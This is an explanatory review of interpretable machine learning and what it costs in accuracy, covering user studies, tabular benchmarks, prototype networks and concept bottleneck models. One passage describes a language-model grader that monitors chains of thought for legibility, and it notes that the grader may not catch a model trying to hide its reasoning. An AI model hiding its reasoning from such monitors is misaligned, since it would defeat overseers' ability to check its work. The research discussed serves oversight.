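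Bell and colleagues then surveyed 168 people who worked in education about the student models and 168 who worked in property about the housing models. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model. For each model, they had to predict its output for a particular student or house, name its most important feature, and rate how well they understood it. Everyone saw a summary of which features mattered most overall. With the interpretable model, they also saw its formula or tree diagram. With the black box, some of them saw a chart from SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction.

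The survey found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and people found the interpretable models more confusing. When asked for the most important feature of the housing model, only 20 of the 76 people who saw a tree diagram answered correctly, compared with 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula. Many people who saw a tree chose the feature at the top or at the end of a branch, although the instructions had told them which features mattered most.

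Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no simple trade-off, and that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. Their survey did not fully test the second claim, because its black box was a random forest, which was no more precise than the decision tree on the top quarter of houses. The survey did not include XGBoost, the model with the seven-point lead, though people might have understood it just as well, since they would have seen the same kinds of summary and chart. The student data also included absences and failures from the year the models were predicting, which made the task easier and may have hidden a difference between the models.

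The survey also measured only one kind of understanding. Bell and colleagues compare their users with people who can operate a television without knowing how it makes a picture. That level of understanding may be enough for a teacher who wants to anticipate which students the model will flag, but not for an auditor who needs to know whether the model would treat two students differently because of their parents' education. Predicting a model's output is also the type of task that gave misleading results in Buçinca and colleagues' study, a limitation Bell and colleagues acknowledge.

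### What a proxy can replace

Testing people is expensive, so most researchers use a proxy, which Doshi-Velez and Kim accept if earlier experiments on people have shown that it works. Sparsity, which means using few features, has some experimental support. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people predicted a clear model's output much better when it used two features than when it used eight. A researcher could therefore use sparsity to compare two formulas that people will work out by hand, but not to show that people will catch a formula's mistakes. Sparsity also doesn't help compare models of different kinds, because nobody knows how many features are as hard to take in as one example photograph.

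A small verifier model can score thousands of solutions cheaply, and researchers can test whether it resists solutions written to fool it. Such a model can replace human judges when the solutions only need to be checkable by a machine. It cannot show that people will find a solution easy to follow, because it may rely on patterns that no reader would notice. Kirchner and colleagues still had to give solutions to human judges to test that.

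A language model that grades other models' reasoning is useful for noticing changes, such as a new training method making a model's chain of thought harder to read. Emmons and colleagues checked their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by damaging good chains of thought in three ways: encoding them as strings of characters, rewriting them in an invented language, or deleting important steps. The grader gave the undamaged text nearly full marks for legibility and the encoded or rewritten text half marks or less.

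The researchers revised the grader's instructions until its scores on a set of handmade examples matched their own, so its success on those examples is weaker evidence than it looks. They then tested it on a larger set of damaged texts, which is better evidence, but both checks show only that the grader notices kinds of damage the researchers thought of. Emmons and colleagues warn that models may become unreadable in other ways, and that the grader cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to hide its reasoning.

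### Questions to ask about a reported cost

- Does the figure give the performance gap, the extra resources or the curve, and would another measure of performance change it?
- Did the researchers give the baseline equal tuning, pretraining and computing power?
- Did they choose the final versions before looking at the test data?
- Did the requirement really restrict the system, or did information get around it?
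- Did they test on data unlike the training data?
- Did the system learn under the requirement, or did the researchers impose it afterwards?
- Who tried to understand the output, and what did they have to do with it?

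## Do interpretable models match black boxes on data in tables?

Hospitals, courts and banks keep much of their data about people in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or number of missed payments. Interpretable models should have their best chance of matching black boxes on this kind of data. People usually know what the columns mean, and the outcomes are often partly random, so many different models may predict about equally well.

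### How readable models make a prediction

A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example, which an algorithm called RiskSLIM learned from data, that estimates the chance that someone will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, up to two more for other details of their arrest record, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. A man released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, but he would score 0 if he were released at 45 with the same record.

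RiskSLIM gives each column a whole-number weight from −10 to 10 and drops any column whose weight is zero. It chooses the weights that minimise the error on past cases plus a penalty, λ, for every column it keeps. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but Rudin warns that this tends to produce inaccurate models.

Algorithms that find the best small decision tree minimise the share of training cases the tree gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each endpoint. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best four-endpoint tree gets 32% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.36. A five-endpoint tree that gets 31.5% wrong has a total of 0.365, so the algorithm keeps the smaller tree. It can't try every tree, so it works out the lowest total that any extension of a partial tree could reach, and discards all those extensions if it has already found a tree with a lower total. Older methods such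 as CART add one question at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

An additive model has a curve for each column. It reads a value off each curve and adds the values up. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that can also include some pairwise terms, which are grids showing what two columns contribute together beyond their separate curves:

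score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a bank uses an EBM to predict whether a customer will fail to repay a loan. The numbers for one customer, which are invented, might look like this:

| What the model reads | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | −1.5 |
| Two late payments in the past year | +0.9 |
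| 80% of the credit limit in use | +0.6 |
| Oldest account is 12 years old | −0.4 |
| Late payments and credit use together | +0.2 |
| Total | −0.2 |

A score of −0.2 corresponds to a 45% chance of default. The loan officer can see that the late payments raised the estimate most. If both late-payment entries were zero, the score would be −1.3 and the chance of default 21%.

The training algorithm builds the curves from thousands of tiny decision trees. It takes the columns in turn, each time adding a tree that uses only that column and slightly reduces the remaining error. A column's curve is the sum of its trees. The algorithm then looks for the pairs of columns that would reduce the remaining error most. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, three popular black boxes for tables, also add up many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. But each of their trees can use many columns,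 so nobody can combine them into one curve per column.

### Rudin's claim and her evidence

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must *necessarily* be traded for interpretability. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns are meaningful to people. On such data, she writes, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules, once an analyst has prepared the data properly. She criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

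Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An algorithm called CORELS learned a list of three rules for the same task. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list for its λ. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives.

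COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which officials have to type in. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. The three rules need only a person's age, sex and prior offences, so there is much less to mistype.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of complexity than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Matching its accuracy shows that courts can do without a secret model, but a complex model trained on the same data might still beat both. Better evidence comes from studies she cites, which found standard machine learning and interpretable methods about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

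FICO's 2018 challenge asked researchers to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) later tested many models on the same kind of data, 10,459 records of home-equity credit lines. It measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random customer who defaults than to a random customer who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After tuning, the EBM, an additive model, and LightGBM both scored 0.799, and TabPFNv2, a large neural network for tables, scored 0.801. Scores varied by about 0.005 between test splits, so the black boxes had no meaningful lead over the EBM. This supports Rudin's claim for additive models, although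 logistic regression, the simplest model, did a little worse at 0.786.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models help researchers improve their data, a benefit that tests on a fixed dataset cannot capture. Her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the researchers could read their models, they noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. But a black box trained on the corrected data might have improved as well. If so, the team needed an interpretable model only while cleaning the data.

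### Results across many datasets

Neither a few examples nor the largest recent comparison of interpretable models can show how often these models match black boxes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. The count of 16 includes four methods twice, once for predicting numbers and once for yes-or-no classification. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, did best. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently ahead.

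Billa and colleagues tested only methods they regard as interpretable, so their study doesn't measure how much accuracy people give up by avoiding black boxes. The "interpretability tax" they report is the much longer training time of models optimised to be small. Rudin thinks this rarely matters in high-stakes decisions, because avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra computing time. Billa and colleagues also describe another team's benchmark of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

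Erickson and colleagues compared interpretable models with black boxes directly. From 1,053 datasets used in earlier research, they kept the 51 that met their standards for realistic prediction tasks, excluding duplicates, artificial data and tables made from images, among others. They tested nearly every model with one default setting and 200 random settings, then gave each model an Elo rating based on how often it beat the others. A model rated 400 points above another should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. They also measured how much lower the best model's error was than each other model's on each dataset.

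| Model, after tuning | Elo rating | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM | 1450 | 9.0% |
| EBM | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1150 | 15.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 882 | 31.4% |

By these ratings, an EBM should beat LightGBM on about 23% of datasets and linear or logistic regression on about 88%, so curves and pairwise terms recover much of the performance that the simplest readable model loses. The Elo rating may overstate the loss because it counts a tiny win the same as a large one. The last column avoids this problem, and by that measure the EBM is much closer to LightGBM than to the linear model.

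Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. The EBM's own developers supplied its range of settings, and some of its training runs went past the one-hour limit, which helped it. Members of the team had developed some of the competing neural networks, but not LightGBM or CatBoost. When Erickson and colleagues combined several tuned versions of each model, the EBM's rating rose by 56 points, more than CatBoost's (14) but less than LightGBM's (82) or that of RealMLP, a neural network (220). Combining versions also makes an EBM harder to read, because each version may include different pairs of columns.

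The average hides large differences between datasets. The table shows AUC after tuning on six of the classification tasks.

| Task | Rows | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a home-equity credit line | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Serious financial trouble | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| Customers who leave a company | 5,000 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
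| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| Airline passengers' satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 |

On the first four tasks, the EBM is as good as LightGBM for most purposes. On the airline task, both models score very well, but the EBM ranks 14 of every 1,000 pairs of passengers in the wrong order, compared with five for LightGBM. How much this difference matters depends on the use, as it did for the house inspections that Bell and colleagues studied.

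Erickson and colleagues didn't include scoring systems or optimal small trees, so their results support EBMs on many tasks but don't show that a scoring table with five entries would do as well. They also tested only on rows from the same source as the training data. An EBM might lose more or less accuracy than a black box when a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer.

### Has the gap widened?

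The strongest black boxes for tables have improved quickly. Some, such as TabPFN, are pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases and the new cases, they predict the missing outcomes in one pass, without further training. The version of TabPFN that Erickson and colleagues tested in 2025 accepted at most 10,000 training rows, so it could handle only 33 of their 51 datasets, but it led on those.

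The report *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) covers all 51. Its developers say the new model beats the tuned and combined versions of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost about 80% of the time, and that a variant that does more computing before it answers beats them more than 93% of the time. These figures need independent confirmation.

EBMs have probably fallen further behind the best black boxes as a result. In 2025, a combined EBM was 240 rating points below a combined LightGBM, and TabPFN-3's 80% win rate over LightGBM is worth about another 240. Together, these gaps suggest that an EBM would beat TabPFN-3 on about one dataset in 17. This rough estimate assumes that ratings from different years fit on one scale, and it counts wins regardless of size. On the home-equity data, the earlier TabPFN beat the EBM by only 0.002.

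### Can people read hundreds of curves?

An additive model's accuracy supports Rudin's claim only if people can read the model. One of the datasets that Erickson and colleagues used, from the telecoms company Orange, has 212 columns describing its customers. The EBM's AUC for predicting which customers would buy a product or service was 0.831, compared with 0.821 for LightGBM and 0.845 for CatBoost. To read the model, a person would have to study up to 212 curves, plus whichever of the 22,366 possible pairs of columns it included. Orange had also removed the column names, so even a single curve would mean little.

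Rudin treats interpretability as a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the columns work together to models with only light constraints on their form. She notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so she favours using few columns when the data are in tables. If an additive model has too many curves, she would penalise each curve, as RiskSLIM penalises each column, until few enough remain.

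That remedy makes the model easier to read but leaves its accuracy uncertain. Erickson and colleagues tuned their EBMs to predict well, without limiting the number of curves a person would have to read. A version with ten curves might do just as well on the Orange data, or much worse, so the full model's results don't show how accurate the smaller one would be.

Rudin also points out that a model made of logical rules can be large while the explanation of each prediction stays short. Additive models are similar. If the six largest contributions to a customer's score add up to 1.7 and the total is 1.9, the other 200 or so add exactly 0.2. A loan officer can therefore explain one decision without studying every curve, but an auditor who wants to know how the model treats all customers still has to study them all.

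### Which datasets produce a gap

On the tasks in the 2025 benchmark that involved predicting a number, often a physical measurement or a price, the EBM did anywhere from slightly better to much worse than LightGBM.

| Quantity to predict | Rows | EBM's typical error compared with LightGBM's |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance expenses | 1,338 | 1% lower |
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | 5% higher |
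| Price of a diamond | 53,940 | 17% higher |
| A property of a protein's structure | 45,730 | 25% higher |
| Noise from an aircraft wing | 1,503 | 32% higher |

Interactions among three or more columns are the most likely cause of the large losses. LightGBM and the EBM both add up small trees over the same columns, and differ mainly in that LightGBM can combine three or more columns freely. An EBM can show that a drug's effect depends on a patient's age, and separately that it depends on their sex. It can't show that age changes the drug's effect differently in men and women, because that involves three columns. Erickson and colleagues did not test this explanation by adding larger groups of columns to the EBM, so other differences in how the models learn may contribute.

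Some interactions disappear if the analyst changes what the model predicts. If a diamond's price is roughly a value for its weight multiplied by a value for its clarity, the logarithm of the price is roughly the sum of two curves, one for weight and one for clarity. An EBM that predicted the logarithm might lose less than 17%. Erickson and colleagues did no such preparation beyond what came with the datasets, and they acknowledge that it could change the ranking of the models. Rudin means this kind of work when she says the two kinds of model perform alike after preprocessing. Symbolic regression might also help, because a formula can multiply several columns and stay short.

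The number of rows alone is a poor guide to whether an interpretable model will match a black box. The EBM nearly matched LightGBM at predicting financial trouble in a dataset of 150,000 people, but was far behind at predicting wing noise in a dataset of 1,503 measurements. More data helps a flexible model pull ahead only if there are patterns that the interpretable one can't express. Whether someone will repay a loan depends partly on events that no column records, so a black box may have few additional patterns to use. Wing noise follows physical laws and depends much more predictably on a few measured quantities.

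Raw measurements can also produce a gap. One dataset in the benchmark is for detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread with microwave sensors, and nearly all of its 30 columns are numbers. The EBM's AUC was 0.975, about the same as the 0.978 of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, but a pretrained neural network reached 0.992. Since LightGBM did not share this advantage, the neural network was probably finding patterns spread across many readings, which no single curve or small tree captures well. Sensor readings like these also don't meet Rudin's condition, because a single one means little to a person.

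Billa and colleagues tried to predict which interpretable model would do best on a dataset from characteristics such as its size and how close to linear it is. Their predictions were reliable when the task was to predict a number, but not for classification, which suggests that an analyst with a classification task will have to try several models. These predictions did not cover how much worse the best interpretable model would do than a black box.

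Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A regulator could then judge whether a claimed advantage justified the secrecy or complexity. A company that wants to sell its black box has a reason to tune the interpretable model carelessly, so the regulator would also need the data, or an independent team with access to it.

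## What does it cost to make an image classifier decide by comparison with known examples?

Scoring tables and additive curves don't help people follow an image classifier, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Birdwatchers justify an identification by comparison, for example by pointing out that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, an image classifier that has to reach its answers through similar comparisons. They tested it mainly on CUB-200, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

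### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet keeps most of an ordinary image network, which researchers call the backbone, and replaces the last part. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 squares. Each square holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the photograph.
2. ProtoPNet compares every square with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length that stands for part of a bird, such as a sparrow's head.
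3. For each prototype, it calculates the squared distance d² to each square's list and turns it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite. It keeps only the highest score from the 49 squares.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up, which gives each species a total. The species with the highest total is the answer.

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against a prototype of its wing. With a weight of 1 each, these scores add 10.9 to the total for that species. A person can look at the two training photographs the prototypes came from, see which regions of the new photograph matched the prototypes,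 and check the sum.

Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together, with the weight between a prototype and a species fixed at 1 if the prototype belongs to that species and −0.5 if it doesn't. This stage minimises the classification error plus two penalties. One is large when no square of a photograph is close to a prototype of the right species, and the other is large when some square is close to a prototype of a wrong one.

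In the second stage, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest square from a training photograph of the same species. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding picture. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a replacement that moves the prototypes only slightly cannot change a confident correct prediction. In the third stage, the algorithm adjusts only the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so a species' total depends mostly on what the bird resembles.

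People can check the comparisons and the addition, but they still can't see why the backbone gives two regions similar lists of numbers.

### Accuracy with different backbones

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same backbones without the prototypes. They cropped every photograph to the bird and trained each system three times. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the baseline with two VGG backbones, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, but less accurate with four backbones from the newer ResNet and DenseNet families, by 0.3 to 3.5 points.

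Adding together the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the 85.1% of a strong black-box model. But the combination uses about three times the computing power of a single network and gives people 30 prototypes per species to read. A fair baseline would also combine three black-box models.

Classifying whole photographs is harder than classifying cropped ones. In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) retrained ProtoPNet on whole photographs and compared it with their own version, in which each prototype consists of several small parts that can shift to fit the bird's pose. The table shows accuracy on the test photographs and also includes results from ProtoPNeXt, a retuned family of prototype networks (Willard et al., 2024).

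| Backbone | Baseline | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 80.7% |

Willard and colleagues chose the ProtoPNeXt versions on validation data. When they chose by test score instead, the ResNet-50 version reached 87.0%. They held back 10% of the training photographs for validation, so their figures are slightly low compared with the others. One of their tables seems to have the VGG and DenseNet headings swapped, so the loss of 4.2 points it lists for VGG-16, from 78.2% to 74.0%, would belong to DenseNet-121.

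Letting the parts shift contributed little to the improvement over ProtoPNet. With ResNet-50, Donnelly and colleagues' network scored 86.4% whether or not the parts could shift. Most of the gain probably came from comparing lists of numbers by the angle between them instead of the distance, which also improved results for Willard and colleagues with all six backbones.

### Why the sign changes

On whole photographs, ProtoPNet lost 3.6 points with ResNet-34 and 4.9 with the larger ResNet-152, but gained 2.4 with ResNet-50, which is between them in size. Pretraining probably explains the difference. Donnelly and colleagues, like Willard and colleagues, pretrained only their ResNet-50 prototype networks on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They pretrained the others on ImageNet, a general image collection.

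The paper does not report how the ResNet-50 baseline was pretrained. Its accuracy of 78.7% falls between those of the ResNet-34 (76.0%) and ResNet-152 (79.2%) baselines, as would be expected if it was also pretrained on ImageNet. If so, the prototype network's gain reflects better pretraining.

Results on photographs of dog breeds support this explanation. ProtoPNeXt reached 85.4% accuracy with DenseNet-161 and 78.8% with VGG-19, but only 66.8% with ResNet-50, the best backbone for birds. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, while iNaturalist consists mostly of wild species.

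The gains with VGG may come partly from batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers to make training steadier. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) rebuilt ProtoPNet with two versions of VGG-19. On the birds, the plain version reached 76.4% and the version with batch normalisation reached 79.2%. They suspect that Chen and colleagues used the second version. If the baseline was a plain VGG-19, much of its 2.9-point deficit could have come from the lack of batch normalisation.

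The baselines may also have been weak. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) trained their own black boxes with a simple recipe: a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a standard error measure, 100 passes through the training photographs and random mirror-image flips. The table compares these black boxes with Chen and colleagues' results and with the best of the five other prototype designs that Tan and colleagues list.

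| Backbone | Chen and colleagues' baseline | Tan and colleagues' baseline | ProtoPNet | Best other prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 86.2% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 80.2% | 84.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 85.9% | 80.1% | 84.7% |

Against the new baselines, ProtoPNet loses 3.1 to 8.2 points, and its advantage with VGG-19 disappears. The best later prototype networks range from 0.7 points ahead to 2.4 behind. These comparisons are rough, because Tan and colleagues don't specify whether they cropped their bird photographs as Chen and colleagues did. Picking the best of five designs by test score also slightly favors the prototype networks. Still, the original design probably lost several points of accuracy on birds, and later designs recovered most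 of them.

### Larger datasets and transformers

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a network with ten prototypes for each would have 10,000. Tan and colleagues ran the published code of four prototype networks on ImageNet, using a ResNet-34 that is 75.1% accurate without prototypes. ProtoPNet reached 65.5%, a loss of 9.6 points, and Deformable ProtoPNet reached 63.4%, a loss of 11.7. The other two networks needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics card memory even to process one image at a time. Tan and colleagues changed the number of categories and prototypes in the code but describe no other tuning, so further tuning might reduce these losses.

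Tan and colleagues' method avoids retraining. An ordinary classifier scores each category by multiplying a picture's features by that category's list of weights. The method splits each list into a few lists that add up exactly to the original, so the accuracy cannot change. It first looks for groups of features that often occur together, which tend to correspond to parts such as a head or a wing. These parts can't reproduce the weights exactly, so the method divides the remainder among them while trying to keep each part's highlighted regions looking the same.

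Without the remainder, ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet was 16.4% with three parts per category and 28.4% with ten. Most of the accuracy therefore depended on the remainder, which the method did not find by looking for parts. A person who sees a highlighted wing could assume that the wing explains the score, when much of the score may come from the remainder. The method preserves accuracy because it doesn't restrict the classifier, so it doesn't show that a classifier can decide by comparison without losing accuracy.

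Tan and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and lets the description of each patch depend on all the others. Such a network usually classifies from the class token, a separate list of numbers with no location in the picture. They used the average of the patches' descriptions instead, so that they could show which regions matched. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3%, compared with 80.7% from the class token. This 4.4-point drop is part of the accuracy lost by requiring explanations that point to places in the picture, though a transformer trained from the start to use the average might lose less. The regions for different parts also overlapped more in the transformer than in ResNet-34.

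### Do the prototypes look similar to people?

ProtoPNet's explanation is useful only if regions it scores as similar also look similar to a person, for the same reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by adding noise to photographs. They chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a bird's head, and searched for noise that would move the best match elsewhere, such as to the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. ProtoPNet still identified the right species in the altered photographs.

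To measure how often this works, they tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with ResNet-34. So a ProtoPNet can give the right answer with an absurd explanation. Somebody has to design the noise, so the result doesn't show how often explanations go wrong on normal photographs. Ordinary image classifiers are also easy to fool this way.

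Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is closer to normal use. They applied JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller but leaves faint marks, to all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. The ResNet-34 ProtoPNet was 82.1% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 46.1% accurate when none were compressed, because it had learned to use the marks. Its explanations still showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts and did not show that the marks mattered.

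Misleading comparisons are most worrying where people can't easily judge the match themselves. If a prototype network relied on a mark left by a hospital's scanner, a doctor who saw two similar patches of tissue side by side might still accept the comparison. Most people can tell a bird's head from its stomach, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such flaws are harder to notice in medical images.

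Tan and colleagues report consistency scores for ordinary photographs, which give the share of prototypes that match the same body part from one photograph to the next. The original ProtoPNet scored between 15% and 32%, depending on the backbone. The best later prototype networks scored between 47% and 63%, so many of their prototypes still have no fixed meaning that a person could learn.

Sometimes the explanation helps people see what went wrong. One of Willard and colleagues' networks classified a photograph of a nighthawk as a chuck-will's-widow, a similar speckled bird. The explanation showed that the network had matched the nighthawk's speckled breast with the other bird's speckled wing. A birdwatcher who saw this match would have a reason to reject the answer.

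### What it costs to repair the explanations

Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from photographs with deliberately misleading noise. With ResNet-18, this cut the success rate of their attack from 99.5% to 34%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. With ResNet-34, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 27% and accuracy from 79.6% to 58.8%. These accuracy losses of about 20 points are far larger than the loss from using prototypes.

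The compression problem could be reduced with a smaller loss of accuracy. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, whatever the species, meant that compression marks no longer indicated the species. Similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. On uncompressed photographs, ResNet-34 reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for a network trained only on uncompressed photographs, and the other two backbones lost almost no accuracy. A developer has to know about the marks to use this repair, and the explanations don't reveal them.

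Willard and colleagues tuned networks to look for better prototypes. They gave each network a quality score out of 100, the average of its scores for consistency, stability and sparsity. Stability measures whether a prototype still matches the same place after random noise is added. Sparsity rewards having few prototypes, so one per species would score 100 and ten would score 10.

They tuned the networks first for accuracy alone, then for accuracy multiplied by quality. From the second set, they could pick either the most accurate network or the one with the highest product. The table gives accuracy, then quality.

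| Choice | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for accuracy | 86.4%, 67.6 | 80.7%, 60.0 | 74.1%, 50.6 |
| Tuned for both, most accurate | 86.2%, 81.4 | 79.2%, 73.6 | 73.5%, 63.6 |
| Tuned for both, best product | 83.8%, 85.9 | 77.9%, 85.6 | 69.8%, 87.8 |

With ResNet-50, the first 13.8-point gain in quality lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the next 4.5-point gain lowered it by another 2.4. The network with 86.2% accuracy has 253 prototypes for 200 species, compared with 2,000 in the original design, so people can look through all of them in a reasonable time. For VGG-19, the last step raised quality by 24 points and lowered accuracy by 3.7, a tradeoff some developers would accept.

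These quality scores are proxies, and Willard and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave out other qualities people would want from a prototype. A prototype can land on the same part of every bird while the network responds to something there that people don't notice. The stability measure uses random noise, so a network with a high score might still be vulnerable to the carefully designed noise in Hoffmann and colleagues' attack.

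## What does it cost to make a classifier decide through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model has to describe its input in terms that people have chosen, and it can use only that description to reach an answer. A prototype network can show a birdwatcher that two birds' heads match, but it doesn't put into words what they have in common. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built bottleneck models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify the 200 bird species in CUB-200.

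### From picture to concepts to answer

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns a picture x into one score for each concept, such as "hooked beak" or "bone spurs". The second, f, predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues made g by resizing one layer of an ordinary image network to hold one number per concept. For birds, f was a weighted sum of the scores, and for X-rays it was a small neural network, which is harder to follow.

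People have to label the training pictures with concepts as well as answers. Koh and colleagues then trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and f learns separately to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's predicted scores, errors included.
- Joint: both parts learn together, minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

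If λ is zero, the concepts have no influence and the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer.

### The loss on birds and X-rays

The X-ray task had 36,369 examples and ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists use to assign the grade. Grades ran from 0 to 3, and the table gives the typical (root mean square) error in the grade. The bird task had 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes.

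| Model | X-rays: typical error | Birds: misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Concept bottleneck models did no worse than an ordinary network on the X-rays, but they were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate on the birds. The sequential bottleneck made 39% more mistakes on birds than the ordinary network, though Koh and colleagues call the models comparable.

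The last row is arguably the fairer baseline because its network also received the concept labels, which are extra information that the ordinary network in the fourth row never had. It learned to predict the concepts as a side task, but its answer didn't have to depend on them. Compared with this baseline, the bottleneck's advantage on X-rays is no larger than the variation between training runs, and it loses 3.7 to 8.1 points on birds.

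Good concepts can also make up for a shortage of data. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the input has d numbers, k concepts depend linearly on the input, and the label depends linearly on the concepts. Let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. With a large training set, the bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of a model without one, is at most

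((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 input numbers, ten concepts, a label noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the limit rises to about half. These limits assume that the label depends on the picture only through the concepts.

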